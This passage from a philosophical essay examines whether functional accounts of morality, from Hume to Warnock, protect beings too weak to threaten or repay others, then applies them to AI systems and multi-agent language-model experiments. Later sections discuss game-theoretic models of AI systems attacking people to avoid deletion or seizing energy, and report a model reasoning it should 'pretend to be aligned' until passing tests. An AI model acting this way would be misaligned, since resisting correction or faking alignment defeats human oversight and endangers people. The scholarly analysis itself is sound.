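The studies also rely on what ethnographers happened to notice and write down. Even if everyone agreed that cooperation is good, that wouldn't prove that moral judgment makes people cooperate more, which Cain doubts.

### Purity, the self, rank and war

Many moral codes include rules that don't seem to help anyone cooperate. Suppose a religion forbids eating shellfish, and one of its members lives alone on a beach covered with them. He has no conflict with anyone, and obeying the rule leaves him hungrier.

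Defenders of the functional account can respond to such rules in three ways. Keeping a difficult diet may show that people are committed to their group, so that others can trust them. This would be a function, but it needs evidence, such as groups becoming less trusting when they give up such rules. The rules may also be a side effect of something useful. Kitcher thinks that belief in unseen beings who watch and punish made people more likely to follow rules about sharing and violence. People who believed in such a god would also have a reason to follow his supposed wishes about food. Finally, defenders can use Mackie's narrow sense of morality, which excludes the rule about shellfish because the rule doesn't protect anyone else. This is a reasonable use of the word, but defenders who adopt it can no longer claim to explain everything that people regard as moral.

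Duties to oneself raise a similar problem. Cain mentions the idea that people have an obligation not to waste their talents. Joyce thinks Robinson Crusoe would have no need for morality, but many people would say that he shouldn't drink himself senseless every day, even if no ship will ever come. Kitcher's later functions help explain such duties. A band that depends on its toolmakers has a reason to praise hard work, and its members may come to value it for its own sake. In *Self-Conceptions and Evolution*, a commentary on Kitcher's book before its publication, Wallimann-Helmer (2009) argues that ethics makes it possible for people to have conceptions of themselves, as well as reducing conflict. Both suggestions seem plausible, but they make step 6 a claim about one function among several.

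Codes that uphold hierarchy pose a different problem, because they often do prevent conflict. A village where everyone believes that peasants should obey their lord may be more peaceful than one where people argue about who should rule. Curry and his colleagues counted deference to superiors as cooperative, so a code like this supports their theory. But for Kitcher, it may distort the ethical project if it teaches the lord to ignore what the peasants want. He is then using the function of morality to criticise actual codes, so their existence can't be straightforward evidence for his theory.

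War is the clearest example of how the senses of function can differ. A code of bravery and revenge, like patriotism, can help people cooperate within their own village but make it harder for them to live in peace with the next one. According to Cain, Tomasello thinks that groups whose morality made them cooperate better could outlast or absorb their rivals. Where they did so by fighting, success in war helps to explain why their moral codes spread. But someone who wants to make the human predicament less bad has no reason to give morality the purpose of winning wars now.

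## Beings too weak to threaten or repay

When one village conquers another, the losers may have no way to hurt the winners and nothing to offer that the winners can't simply take. Step 1 of the argument says that beings live together and can help or harm each other. "Each other" can be a demanding condition, because it requires the weak to be able to help or harm the strong. Hobbes thought people met it because even the weakest can kill the strongest, and Hart thought they did because even the strongest have to sleep. Neither point helps a newborn baby, a man with advanced dementia or a hen, so they have no moral claims if having such claims requires rough equality.

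### Hume's powerless creatures

In the third section of the *Enquiry*, Hume imagines a rational species living among humans, so weak in body and mind that its members can't resist us or "make us feel the effects of their resentment" however badly we provoke them. He thinks the laws of humanity would require us to treat these creatures gently, but that justice wouldn't restrain us. He also thinks they couldn't have rights or property, and would keep their possessions only as long as we let them.

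Hume reasons here as he does about plenty and extreme want. Rules of justice would be useless because humans would never suffer any inconvenience from using such a secure power. But this shows only that the rules would be useless to humans, since the creatures would find them extremely useful. Hume can ignore this because he says our dealings with the creatures couldn't be called society, "which supposes a degree of equality". So his definition of society excludes them more than any point about usefulness does.

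Hume says this is plainly the situation of humans with regard to animals. He writes that the "great superiority" of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to see their relation to the Indians in the same way, and that they threw off all restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He adds that in many nations men have reduced women to something like slavery and made them incapable of owning property. He thinks that united men everywhere have enough physical force to maintain this "severe tyranny", but that women can usually break up the men's alliance through social skill and charm, and so share in the rights of society.

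Hume doesn't approve of how Europeans treated the Indians or how men treated women. "Tempted" and "imagine" suggest that he thought the Europeans were wrong about the Indians, and he wouldn't have called men's power over women a "tyranny" if he thought it harmless. But his theory has trouble explaining why the treatment was unjust. If the Europeans' mistake was to overestimate their own power, a sufficiently complete conquest would have made their conduct just. It also doesn't easily explain why an elderly widow whom no man wants to please has as good a claim to her farm as a charming one, as she surely does.

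### Power or dependence

Most commentators take Hume's condition to be rough equality of power. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, argues that the condition is interdependence, so that justice applies between beings who need one another. He points out that Hume tests the other circumstances of justice by imagining opposite extremes, such as plenty and extreme want. Shortly after discussing the powerless creatures, Hume imagines people who can each survive and even reproduce alone, and says that they would be incapable of justice. Nothing suggests that they are weak. Cruise concludes that the two cases are opposite extremes of dependence, since the creatures depend on us completely and the solitary people don't need anybody. He adds that strength can't be the condition, since Hume excludes animals from justice and many of them are stronger than humans.

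The table shows where the two readings differ.

| | Are they roughly equal in power? | Do they need each other? |
|---|---|---|
| Two farmers of similar strength who harvest together | Yes | Yes |
| Two hunters of similar strength on distant islands | Yes | No |
| A warlord and the only doctor in his valley | No | Yes |
| A warlord and a beggar | No | No |

Interdependence gives a better result for the doctor. The warlord could easily kill her, but he would regret it the next time he fell ill, so he has a reason to deal fairly with her. But if he can chain her up and force her to treat him, he no longer needs her consent, even though he still needs her medicine.

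Hume's creatures seem to be in the position of the chained doctor. Cruise says only the creatures could benefit from the interaction, but Hume describes their "servile obedience" and says they must instantly give up whatever humans covet, so the humans apparently gain a good deal. Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, describes the creatures as a class of slaves, and a slave-owner may depend on his slaves for everything he eats. If such dependence were enough for justice, Hume would be wrong about his own example. The condition must therefore be that each side needs the other's *willing* cooperation, and how much the strong need it depends on what they can get by force. Cruise is probably right that bodily strength isn't what matters, since Hume thought women could win rights from physically stronger men, but power in some form is still part of the condition.

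Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, interprets the equality instead as a shared capacity to recognise violations of one's rights and resent them effectively. On her reading, humans could assign rights to the powerless creatures, but humans would also have to make any complaint about violations. The law treats babies in much this way, since guardians go to court for them. A being's inability to complain therefore looks like a reason to appoint someone to speak for it rather than deny it rights.

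### What humanity protects

Cruise accepts that future generations, people with the most debilitating disabilities and people in a persistent vegetative state fall outside Hume's justice, because nobody can cooperate with them, but he denies that this leaves them unprotected. Allen Buchanan had worried that a theory of this kind would let people test bullets on those who contribute nothing, or bronze them to make lifelike statues. Cruise replies that, for Hume, people have a moral obligation whenever they would disapprove, from the common point of view, of neglecting it, and they would certainly disapprove of the statues. Duties to the weak can therefore be very strict without being duties of justice.

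If so, the dispute may be partly about a word. A disabled man has little reason to care whether his neighbours feed him out of justice or humanity, so long as they feed him. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, doubts that humanity can be relied on for this, writing that it "feels extensive, but acts narrow". Even among people who know each other, it is largely optional, because helping a great deal is admirable but helping less usually isn't vicious. It also leaves the imbalance of power unchanged and doesn't require the strong to put the interests of the weak before their own.

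Her last complaint is that humanity is paternalistic. She uses an example from Michael Ridge, in which travellers with advanced technology find a planet facing an ecological disaster. The inhabitants understand the danger but refuse to leave, and the travellers, convinced that they are doing good, move them to another planet against their will. The travellers are humane, but the inhabitants lack the right to refuse.

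Zagorac overstates how optional humanity is, since she notes that Hume thought parents had a duty to look after their children and the rich a duty to share with those in need. But she is right that it is unreliable. People have a self-interested reason to follow rules of justice, at least when they expect to go on dealing with each other. They have no such reason to treat the powerless humanely, and Hume thought sympathy was too weak to control people's passions. If Hume is right, villagers might sincerely condemn anyone who let a disabled man starve but still not feed him themselves.

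### Gauthier's bargain

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to derive morality without relying on humanity at all. He argued that rational people in situations like the one at the spring would agree to constraints that left them all better off, and that morality consists of those constraints. Moore, in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*, quotes Gauthier's claim that morality can be generated "as a rational constraint from the non-moral premises of rational choice". Gauthier's bargainers know their own strengths and needn't care about each other.

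Two farmers who can each grow 4 sacks of grain alone might agree to work together, grow 12 between them and take 6 each. A man who can't work asks to join them. The total would still be 12, so giving him 2 sacks would leave them with 5 each. If they have no affection for him, they will turn him away.

Another man can do light work. Alone he grows 1 sack, but if he joins the two farmers, the total rises from 12 sacks to 15. That is 2 more than the 13 the three would grow apart. If they split this gain equally, he gets 1⅔ sacks and the farmers get 6⅔ each. He counts as a party to the agreement, but he will still die if he needs 3 sacks to survive the winter.

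Under Gauthier's theory, including animals, small children or a man who can't work may burden the other parties more than it benefits them. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, points out that the agreement in theories like Gauthier's is purely hypothetical, so it would be a mistake to think that these theories exclude animals and small children for being unable to consent. Nor is the man left out because he can't make agreements, since he might be an excellent negotiator.

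Gauthier did put one restraint on the strong before any bargaining begins. He adapted a principle from John Locke, that people may not better their own position by worsening someone else's, so a man can't rob his neighbours and then bargain from the strength he gained. But the reason to accept this restraint is that people won't willingly cooperate with someone who has robbed them, so it protects only those whose cooperation is worth having. Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with the most severe disabilities fall outside a morality tied to mutual benefit.

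Andrew I. Cohen argues in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism* (2016) that a contractarian theory can give human persons equal moral standing in some respects, and give many animals enough standing to require "decent treatment". One way to reach such a result is to appeal to what the bargainers already care about. A farmer who loves his dog may refuse to join any scheme that lets his neighbours poison it. But this does not protect a stray, and it makes the protection of the weak depend on the very sympathies that are supposed to be too limited.

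### Barry and Nussbaum

The political philosopher Brian Barry thought that Hume and Rawls each had two theories of justice. The first, according to *Someone Else's Shoes* in the London Review of Books, is one they share with Glaucon and Hobbes. It starts from people's existing preferences and works out their future mutual advantage. Barry preferred the second, in which justice is a matter of impartiality. Cruise lists him among the critics who object that justice exists partly to protect the weak from the strong, so great inequality should make justice more urgent. Barry also pointed out that humans might one day be the weaker party.

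A defender of mutual advantage could reply that these critics assume what justice is for. The objection is harder to answer when the strong have caused the weakness. Suppose a lord wants to stop dealing fairly with his peasants. If he owes justice only to people with power, he can disarm them, forbid them to learn to read and break up their meetings until they can't resist him, and nothing he takes from them after that is unjust. A theory must be mistaken if it implies that oppression stops being unjust once it succeeds. Gauthier could object that the lord has bettered his position by worsening theirs, but only if the lord still needs something from them that he can't get by force.

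Martha Nussbaum's *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) discusses three groups that she thinks social contract theories treat badly: people with disabilities, people in other countries and non-human animals. She argues that these theories confuse who makes the rules with whom the rules are for. If the rule-makers are rough equals who expect to gain from cooperating, everyone else has to wait for their charity. Zagorac reports that Nussbaum includes women among those Hume's criteria exclude. That seems unfair to Hume, who said women usually win a share of society's rights, though it is fair to criticize his account of how they win it.

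Rawls excluded animals from justice for a different reason. According to a post on Robert Garner's website, Rawls did so mainly because he thought only "moral persons" are entitled to justice, though he didn't rule out protecting animals from cruelty. This still ties a claim to justice to being the kind of creature that could take part in making the rules.

Defenders of mutual advantage can deal with some dependence by considering whole lives. A baby will probably work one day, and an old woman has already done her share, so a village can support both and still benefit all its members. But this argument doesn't cover someone who needs constant care from birth to death, or a wild animal, because neither ever repays the help they are given.

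Trade can bring foreigners within the boundaries of justice. Hume thought these boundaries grow as people's views widen and "the force of their mutual connexions" increases, first from families to societies and then to several societies that deal with each other. This account is plausible as history, but it leaves out a poor country with nothing to sell.

Future people can't trade with us, but we can poison their water. Family affection protects them for a while. Suppose people care about each generation half as much as the one before, so that a unit of harm counts as 1/2 if it falls on their children, 1/4 if it falls on their grandchildren, and so on. A village can save 1 unit by burying its waste in cheap barrels that will eventually leak and do 1,000 units of harm. If the barrels will leak after eight generations, the harm counts as about 3.9, and the villagers buy better ones. If they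 will leak after ten, the harm counts as slightly less than 1, and the villagers use the cheap ones, even though just as many people will fall ill.

### Whoever can suffer

Warnock separated the two questions that Nussbaum accuses contract theorists of confusing. He thought that only rational beings can be moral agents, because only they can use moral principles to make the predicament less bad. But he thought morality is properly for the benefit of any being that can suffer from the predicament. That includes people who will never be able to reason, and he didn't justify including them by saying they might have become rational. On this view, step 1 requires only that some beings can help or harm others.

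Villagers who could burn down a polluting tannery upstream have some protection even if the tanners don't care about them. But a being that can't threaten anyone or offer anything in return depends entirely on how much other people happen to care about it. If limited sympathies are the main problem, as Warnock thought, the weak suffer from them most, and a morality that counteracted limited sympathies only among equals would miss the worst cases.

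Mackie's position is less clear. He defined narrow morality as protecting "persons other than the agent", which taken literally excludes animals. In *Ethics*, however, he extends moral concern to animals and to people with permanent severe disabilities. He argues that a humane disposition is a vital part of morality's core, and that anyone who has it will be disgusted by cruelty wherever it occurs. But humane dispositions, like honest ones, can be selective; many farmers, for example, have been gentle with their children but indifferent to their pigs.

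### A woman with no protector

Suppose a woman in a village of fifty households has had a severe intellectual disability since birth. She can't work, make a promise or hurt anyone. Her parents are dead and nobody is fond of her. She gets cold, hungry and frightened, and she likes sitting in the sun. Looking after her would take ten sacks of grain a year, or a fifth of a sack from each household.

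On the mutual-advantage version, the households have no obvious reason to pay. Any of them could have a crippling accident, which gives them a reason to insure themselves. But they know they weren't born disabled, so a rule that covers accidents and leaves her out would protect them just as well.

A better suggestion is that any couple might have a disabled child and would want to know that somebody would look after the child when they were dead. They would contribute to a scheme that guaranteed this, and the village would have a reason to keep its word, because other parents would be watching. Such a scheme would protect the woman if her parents had belonged to it, but not if she had been left at the village gate as a baby, and it is hard to believe that a foundling has less of a claim to be fed.

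The villagers might also feed her because they grew up with habits of kindness that they can't easily suppress. That is probably how many people in her position have survived. But on the mutual-advantage version, a villager who managed to stop feeling kindly towards her would only be getting rid of a habit that was against his interests. Even where the version does protect her, its explanation is odd. If someone steals her blanket in January, the theft is wrong mainly because she will be cold, but on this version it is wrong because other parents will lose confidence in the village's insurance.

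The amelioration version easily includes her because she can suffer from other people's indifference. Non-maleficence forbids stealing her blanket, and beneficence requires feeding her. Fairness requires the households to share the cost rather than leave it to whoever lives next door.

But a householder could ask why he should care about the whole predicament rather than his own part in it. Warnock can't answer that caring will benefit him when the person in need is too weak to threaten or repay him. Warnock can say that hunger is as bad for her as for anyone else, but a householder with limited sympathies can agree without helping her.

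The amelioration version explains why the woman is in danger and which dispositions would protect her, but it assumes that protecting her is part of the task. Scarcity and limited sympathies don't determine whose suffering the solution has to reduce. Someone who thought the task was to solve the fifty households' problem could start from the same facts and arrive at the mutual-advantage version.

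A defender of Warnock could reply that leaving the hungry woman out of the problem needs a justification too. A doctor listing the people in a town who have cholera doesn't omit those who can't pay, even if she then refuses to treat them. This is a good reason to count the woman's hunger as part of the problem, but it doesn't give anyone a motive to relieve it.

Sympathy in Hume's sense may supply some of that motive. People who see her shivering will feel something of her distress, whether or not she can do anything for them. But this fact about human psychology would hold just as well if grain were plentiful, and the feeling is strongest in the households that can see her.

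## Whether the account holds for AI systems

The six steps refer to beings, so their wording doesn't exclude machines. But none of the five authors discussed AI systems, so applying the steps to such systems extends the original argument. The four kinds of system described below are illustrations, not a published classification.

An AI system needs computer chips, electricity, and access to data and networks, all of which are scarce. It can "want" more computing power, in the sense that matters for step 2, if it acts in ways that tend to get it more, whether or not it feels anything. It may also be harder to hurt than a person. Hart thought that creatures with strong enough shells would have less need of a rule against killing, and a program running on many computers is similarly protected because it survives the loss of any one of them. But people can still cut off its electricity or retrain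 it to pursue something else.

Training, rather than kinship, explains whom an AI system cares about (step 3), and training can go wrong. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describe researchers who wanted a program to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The program learned to turn the red brick over instead. A system trained to please people might similarly learn to seek their approval without caring how their lives go.

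Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, think this sort of failure is less likely in systems that learn from human writing. Their example is a cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but keep stray phones. Researchers once thought it would be hard to specify what people want here, but a language model has already learned that a phone probably belongs to somebody. This is a fair point about knowledge, but step 3 is about concern, and a pickpocket can know that a phone belongs to somebody without caring about that person.

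### Which systems matter

The mutual-advantage and amelioration versions of the account give moral standing to different AI systems. Suppose one system could shut down a country's power grid but feels nothing, while another can suffer but controls only a toy. People have a selfish reason to reach an agreement with the first, so the mutual-advantage version covers it. On the amelioration version, only the second has a claim to protection, because only it can suffer.

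Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, prefer to ask what a system can do, because behaviour is easier to observe than consciousness. Scientists have no settled theory of consciousness, and philosophers disagree about whether it is enough to make a being matter morally or whether the being must also feel pleasure or pain. Salib and Goldstein add that people seldom grant rights out of kindness when doing so burdens them, as factory farms show, and that the rights they propose to protect human safety would also benefit any system that turned out to have welfare, by letting it choose its own aims.

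That may be true of a system worth bargaining with. But they also argue that giving rights to weak systems would hardly affect human safety, so safety is no reason to give the suffering toy any rights. The toy is in the same position as the foundling at the village gate, except that nobody can be sure the toy suffers.

### A system with no interests of its own

Suppose each household at the spring buys an automatic controller that learns to get its owners as much water as possible. Both controllers pump all night without anyone operating them. A controller doesn't benefit from the water, so steps 2 and 3 don't apply to it, but they still apply to its owners. The households therefore have the same conflict as before.

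*The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) reviews experiments on machines that act for people, and warns that people can use them to disguise or carry out questionable conduct. Some experiments have found that people feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a human does. If people also feel less outrage when a machine takes water, the controllers weaken one of the remedies in step 5. The village's contempt deterred pumping because a household lost 3 units from it. If the neighbours put half the blame on the controller and the household loses only 1.5, pumping alone brings it 3.5, more than the 3 from joint restraint.

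The evidence is mixed. People judge a crash more harshly when a self-driving car causes it than when a human driver does, but when car and driver both fail to prevent a crash, people usually blame the driver more. As Bonnefon and colleagues note, though, anger and punishment don't affect a machine. The remedy therefore has to be rules for the owners. The village could also require every controller to stop at half the water, but that rule would act like a lock on the pump, without giving the controller a morality. The neighbours and the old man downstream still need protection, and the controller needs none on either version.

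### A system with equal concern for everyone

If the controllers gave the neighbours' water the same weight as their owners', the original dilemma would disappear, as it does for households whose *s* is 1. The controllers could still make mistakes, though. *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) models altruistic traders, some of whom know things the others don't. In some cases, even very strong altruism fails to produce a fully efficient result. The model isn't about AI, but a controller that lacked information could fail in a similar way, for example by sending half the village's water to a house with a broken gauge.

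People may also need protection from the system's kindness. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, an online forum post, observes that parents now let children wander much less than before, almost as if children were zoo animals whose keepers put safety before happiness. The post adds that it isn't hard to imagine AI treating people that way. Zagorac's complaint about humanity applies here, because someone with a benevolent, powerful protector still needs the right to refuse.

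Equal concern doesn't settle disagreements either. Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, think a society is a group that stays together because it has ways of resolving conflicts among people who want different things. They reject the idea that its members share some deep objective and disagree only because they misunderstand each other. If they are right, trying to align AI with a single set of values may let one group impose its values on the rest.

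They propose that AI systems should learn what is appropriate in each setting. A comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service assistant, just as people behave differently with friends than at the office. Among strangers, appropriate behaviour depends on norms, which they define as behaviour that people encourage, or whose opposite people discourage, through conventional patterns of approval and disapproval. They call a group's shared sense of what is appropriate "a kind of culturally evolved conflict resolution technology".

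This is close to steps 5 and 6, though it isn't presented as a theory of morality and also covers matters such as dress. Unlike in Warnock's account, conflict can arise from any difference in aims, including those between generous people. Kavka's angels, who disagreed about a dam, would fit it well.

The proposal's weakness is that a group can resolve its conflicts in a way that harms someone. An AI system that learned what was appropriate in a village that bans marriage between castes would help to enforce the ban. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. If the villagers sincerely approve of the ban, the system can object to it only if it has some standard other than their approval.

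*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes one such standard, taken from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon. A principle is unacceptable if anyone it affects could reasonably reject it. Their objection must concern individuals' interests and be one that anyone in a similar position could make, such as that the principle would harm them. If the people affected can't negotiate, an agent can consider each person's standpoint and work out what they could all accept.

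Unlike Gauthier's bargain, this approach counts the objections of people with nothing to trade, such as the couple kept apart by the caste ban and the old man whose stream runs dry. But an agent may imagine their objections wrongly. An AI system with equal concern for everyone would therefore need good dispositions, and the people it serves would need rules that let them overrule it.

### A system that can always use more

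Salib and Goldstein imagine a system whose only goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many, so it can always use more computing power to find them faster. No world would have enough for this system, not even Hume's world of plenty, which had more than the greediest person could want. Steps 1 to 4 therefore apply to it with unusual force, and it could take what people have without disliking them.

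In their model, the system's goals differ from its owner's, it can predict what people will do, and it is strong enough to have some chance in a fight but not sure to win. The law treats it as property. Its owner would rather use the chips for a system that serves him better, so he has a reason to delete it or give it new goals. It can't find primes after that, so it has a reason to resist, and governments would then help the owner. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. With the system's payoff first, the results are:

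| | People leave it alone | People attack |
|---|---|---|
| The system leaves people alone | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| The system attacks | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

These are the payoffs from the spring multiplied by a thousand, and both sides attack for the same reason both households pump. Salib and Goldstein say the threat of punishment wouldn't deter the AI system from attacking, because it already expects people to destroy it.

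They also doubt that giving the system a right not to be deleted would help much. In their example, people who respect this right could make the system work for them, keep 3,500 and leave it 1,500. It would obey, since rebelling would bring it only 1,000. But the result changes if attacking a peaceful opponent brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, and making the system work also yields a total of 3,999. People would have to leave the system more than 1,000 to keep it obedient, so they would keep less than 2,999. They would do better to leave it alone and get 3,000, but then it would attack to get 3,999. Such a right would also benefit the system while leaving people worse off, so the system would doubt that people would keep respecting it.

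Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. The system could then design a vaccine in return for computing time. In their model, each exchange gives each side a payoff of 3, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But a successful attack happens only once, while trade can continue. After 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, so both do better by trading.

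The calculation ignores discounting, which means counting later gains for less. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but in some cases no number would be enough. If *w* is the chance, after each exchange, that there will be another, the expected total is 3/(1 − *w*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *w* is above 0.9994. If *w* is 0.999, the total is 3,000, and no number of further exchanges will raise it. If each exchange were worth 300 instead of 3, *w* would only need to be above 0.94. Whether peace is the better choice therefore depends on how valuable trade is compared with what an attacker could seize, and nobody knows that yet.

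Even if trade is worth more than a successful attack, each side has to trust the other, a problem similar to the one Hobbes's distrustful households faced. Suppose each side gets 6,000 if both trade. A side that trades gets nothing if the other attacks, so it should trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to trade. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains possible, and suggest that granting the rights would help by showing what people intend.

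The system must also have a use for what people can offer. Salib and Goldstein compare such a system to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300 to do them, because she can earn $500 in that half hour. Likewise, a system that is better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its computers so that it could use its chips to find prime numbers.

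This depends on which good is scarce. People don't need computer chips to live, so a system that is short of chips can gain by hiring them. But people do need energy. Salib and Goldstein conclude that if the system is short of energy, its incentive is to take the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark". Hume's argument from scarcity to rules of property depends on people having reason to keep each other alive. Two farmers who both need grain can gain by working together, but a system short of energy gains nothing from a worker who uses more energy than he saves.

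Everyone needs protection from such a system, not only its owner. The owner benefits from replacing it, but anyone who might help him bears the risk that it will fight back. Salib and Goldstein would therefore add legal duties for the system itself, such as not improving its own abilities without human oversight. Once it has property, it has something to lose by breaking those duties. But like Hobbes's Foole, it would still have a reason to break them whenever it could do so undetected, and rules for its owner won't help if he can't control it.

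### Many copies with one goal

Copying changes who conflicts with whom. If a thousand copies of the prime-finding system share one goal, each wants the next chip to go wherever it will find the most primes, even if another copy gets it. Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies with identical goals, if they can coordinate, are best described as a single decision-maker. Step 3 then fails within the group. It would hold if each copy wanted to keep itself running, because each would then want the chip for itself.

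Copies of an AI system that share a goal resemble the villagers who loved their neighbours but drained the next village's spring, because their cooperation with each other need not extend to anyone else. They may also lack the weaknesses that make people roughly equal, such as being vulnerable while asleep, because copies can take turns keeping watch.

Copying also undermines some ordinary ideas of fair shares. If two people and six copies divide 12 units of electricity equally, the people get 3 units between them. If the copies then double their number three times, to 48, the people's combined share falls to 0.48 units. Equal shares are a sensible rule only when nobody can create more claimants at will. Salib and Goldstein similarly think AI systems should have no right to reproduce, because their numbers could quickly exceed the human population and upset the incentives for peace.

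Being alike gives the copies one reason to be honest that the Foole lacked. Suppose that each of a thousand copies secretly breaks one agreement, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of discovery. The chance that people discover at least one breach is about 63 per cent. They could then reasonably stop trusting all the copies, since all have the same goal and were made the same way. A breach that looks safe for one copy is a bad risk for the group, at least while the group needs people's trust. If the group doesn't need that trust, the problem has to be prevented earlier, either by limiting how much the companies that run the system may copy it or by training the original to care about people before anyone copies it.

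### When people are the weaker party

Hume thought humans would owe gentleness, but not justice, to rational creatures too weak to resist them. If AI systems become strong enough, people will be in the creatures' position. By Hume's reasoning, the systems could take whatever people own without being unjust. Only a humane disposition would protect people, and the systems may not have one.

Under the mutual-advantage version, people get less as their power declines. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. War is then worth 40 per cent of the total to each side, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than that. If the AI side instead has a 99 per cent chance of winning and war would destroy only 1 per cent, war is worth about 98 per cent to it and 1 per cent to people. A peaceful bargain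 would leave people with between 1 and 2 per cent. If the AI side is certain to win and war would destroy nothing, people have no bargaining power, though they might still be useful as workers. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system with unlimited power would have no reason to cooperate with people.

They think a system could become extremely powerful and still gain from trade. They also want people to develop defences, such as a shutdown method that works at least some of the time. But their model produces lasting cooperation only if the number of exchanges has no fixed limit. If people could foresee the year when the system would stop needing them, they would have a reason to attack before then, and the system would have a reason to attack before they did.

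On the amelioration version, people still count, because they can go hungry and be afraid however little they can do about it. This gives the right answer about who deserves protection but, as with the woman who had no protector, gives the powerful no motive to help.

*Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* replies to the economist Scott Sumner, who thinks agents tend to become more ethical as they become more intelligent. It gives a probability of more than 90 per cent that the world's dominant beings will cooperate, with ethics at least as advanced as ours, but a much lower probability that they will cooperate with humans. People have become cleverer without treating chickens better. Greater wealth seems to help a little, because kindness then costs people relatively less. The treatment of chickens is only an analogy, but it shows that a morality can work very well among those who made it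 and do nothing for anyone else.

Leibo and colleagues say that an AI system's membership in a political community depends partly on whether humans recognise it. If AI systems ever took over recognising members, people's own membership would depend on those systems.

Once people lose the power to provide incentives, incentives can no longer protect them, so the system would need dispositions that don't depend on incentives. *Artificial Persons* (2026) discusses Rawls's idea of a sense of justice in connection with AI. Citizens with this sense act *from* principles of justice, not merely in accordance with them, so they keep to the principles even when they would gain by breaking them. A society without such citizens may break apart when the balance of power changes. That is the change people would have to fear from AI, and the disposition would have to be in place beforehand, like the soldiers'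 sense of honour.

It would also be hard to tell whether a system had it. Glaucon's shepherd may have seemed a just man until he found the ring. Salib and Goldstein cite an experiment in which Anthropic, an AI company, trained a version of its model Claude to have a bad goal. During testing, the model reasoned that it should "pretend to be aligned" until it had passed.

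## Experiments with AI agents that share scarce resources

Since 2024, researchers have put groups of AI agents into small simulated worlds with scarce resources and recorded what they do. The agents are language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Each agent receives a prompt that describes the situation and lists the possible actions, and responds with a decision. Software then works out the results and adds them to the next prompt.

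These experiments can test parts of steps 4 and 5. The rules guarantee that some combinations of choices waste the resource, so the experiments test whether the models make those choices, and whether talk, punishment or a ruler changes what they choose. The experiments are much weaker evidence about limited concern (step 3). A student in an economics laboratory takes home the money she wins, but a model that wins 50 points only receives a message reporting the score. If it shares, it may be imitating the generous people in the text it learned from, or drawing on the many textbooks that discuss these games.

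### Fishing and robbery in 2024

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation called GovSim. In its main game, five copies of the same AI model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the lake never recovers. The five can therefore take 10 tons each every month, or 120 tons each over a twelve-month run. If they empty the lake in the first month, they get only 20 tons each for the whole run.

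The researchers tested fifteen models on this game and two equivalent ones, about a pasture and a polluted river, running each five times. Most models ruined the resource within a month or two. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4o, made it last the full year in 53 per cent of its runs. When the researchers removed the monthly discussion, the four most successful models overused the resource 22 per cent more. When a newcomer told to care only about its own profit joined an existing group of four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs in which the resource lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

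Another comparison used the old moral question "What if everybody does that?" The researchers added a sentence to each agent's memory, warning that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. But the sentence also gave the agents the exact amount they could safely take, so the groups may have lasted longer because the agents no longer had to work it out. Models that could calculate the safe amount in a separate test also tended to last longer in the ordinary game. Until someone tests groups that are given the number without the moral question, the failures seem to reflect limited intelligence, which is also on Warnock's list, at least as much as limited sympathy.

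Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishing game with three runs for each condition. Large models sustained the fish stock with or without the extra sentence, but smaller ones failed without it. When different models shared a group, a capable model could lead a weaker one to behave more like it.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Leviathan*, tested whether agents would set up something like Hobbes's sovereign. Nine agents running on GPT-3.5 start with 2 units of food and 10 of land each, and eat 1 unit of food a day. They can farm, trade, give things away or rob each other. The victim of a robbery can resist, or concede and become the robber's subordinate in return for protection. In 85 runs, robbery fell on average from 39 per cent of actions before all the agents had submitted to one of them to 4 per cent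 afterwards. Farming rose from 48 to 74 per cent and trade from 13 to 23 per cent.

The simulation's rules explain much of this result, though. The prompt described the agents as self-centred, so it isn't surprising that none of them ever gave anything away. Submission was also permanent, and when an agent submitted, its subordinates came under its new superior too. Each concession by an independent agent left one fewer, and nothing could create a new one, so eight such concessions had to produce a sovereign. This could take a long time, as it did when the researchers cut the agents' memory to a single day. Subordinates also couldn't resist when a superior robbed them, which helps explain why resisted robberies fell from 31 per cent of actions to 1 per cent.

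The decline in robbery is the study's best evidence for step 5, because the rules don't explain it as easily. But the researchers compared earlier and later days of the same runs, so the agents may have learned from experience that robbery was risky. A control group whose agents couldn't submit would help separate the two explanations.

### Reasoning and free-riding

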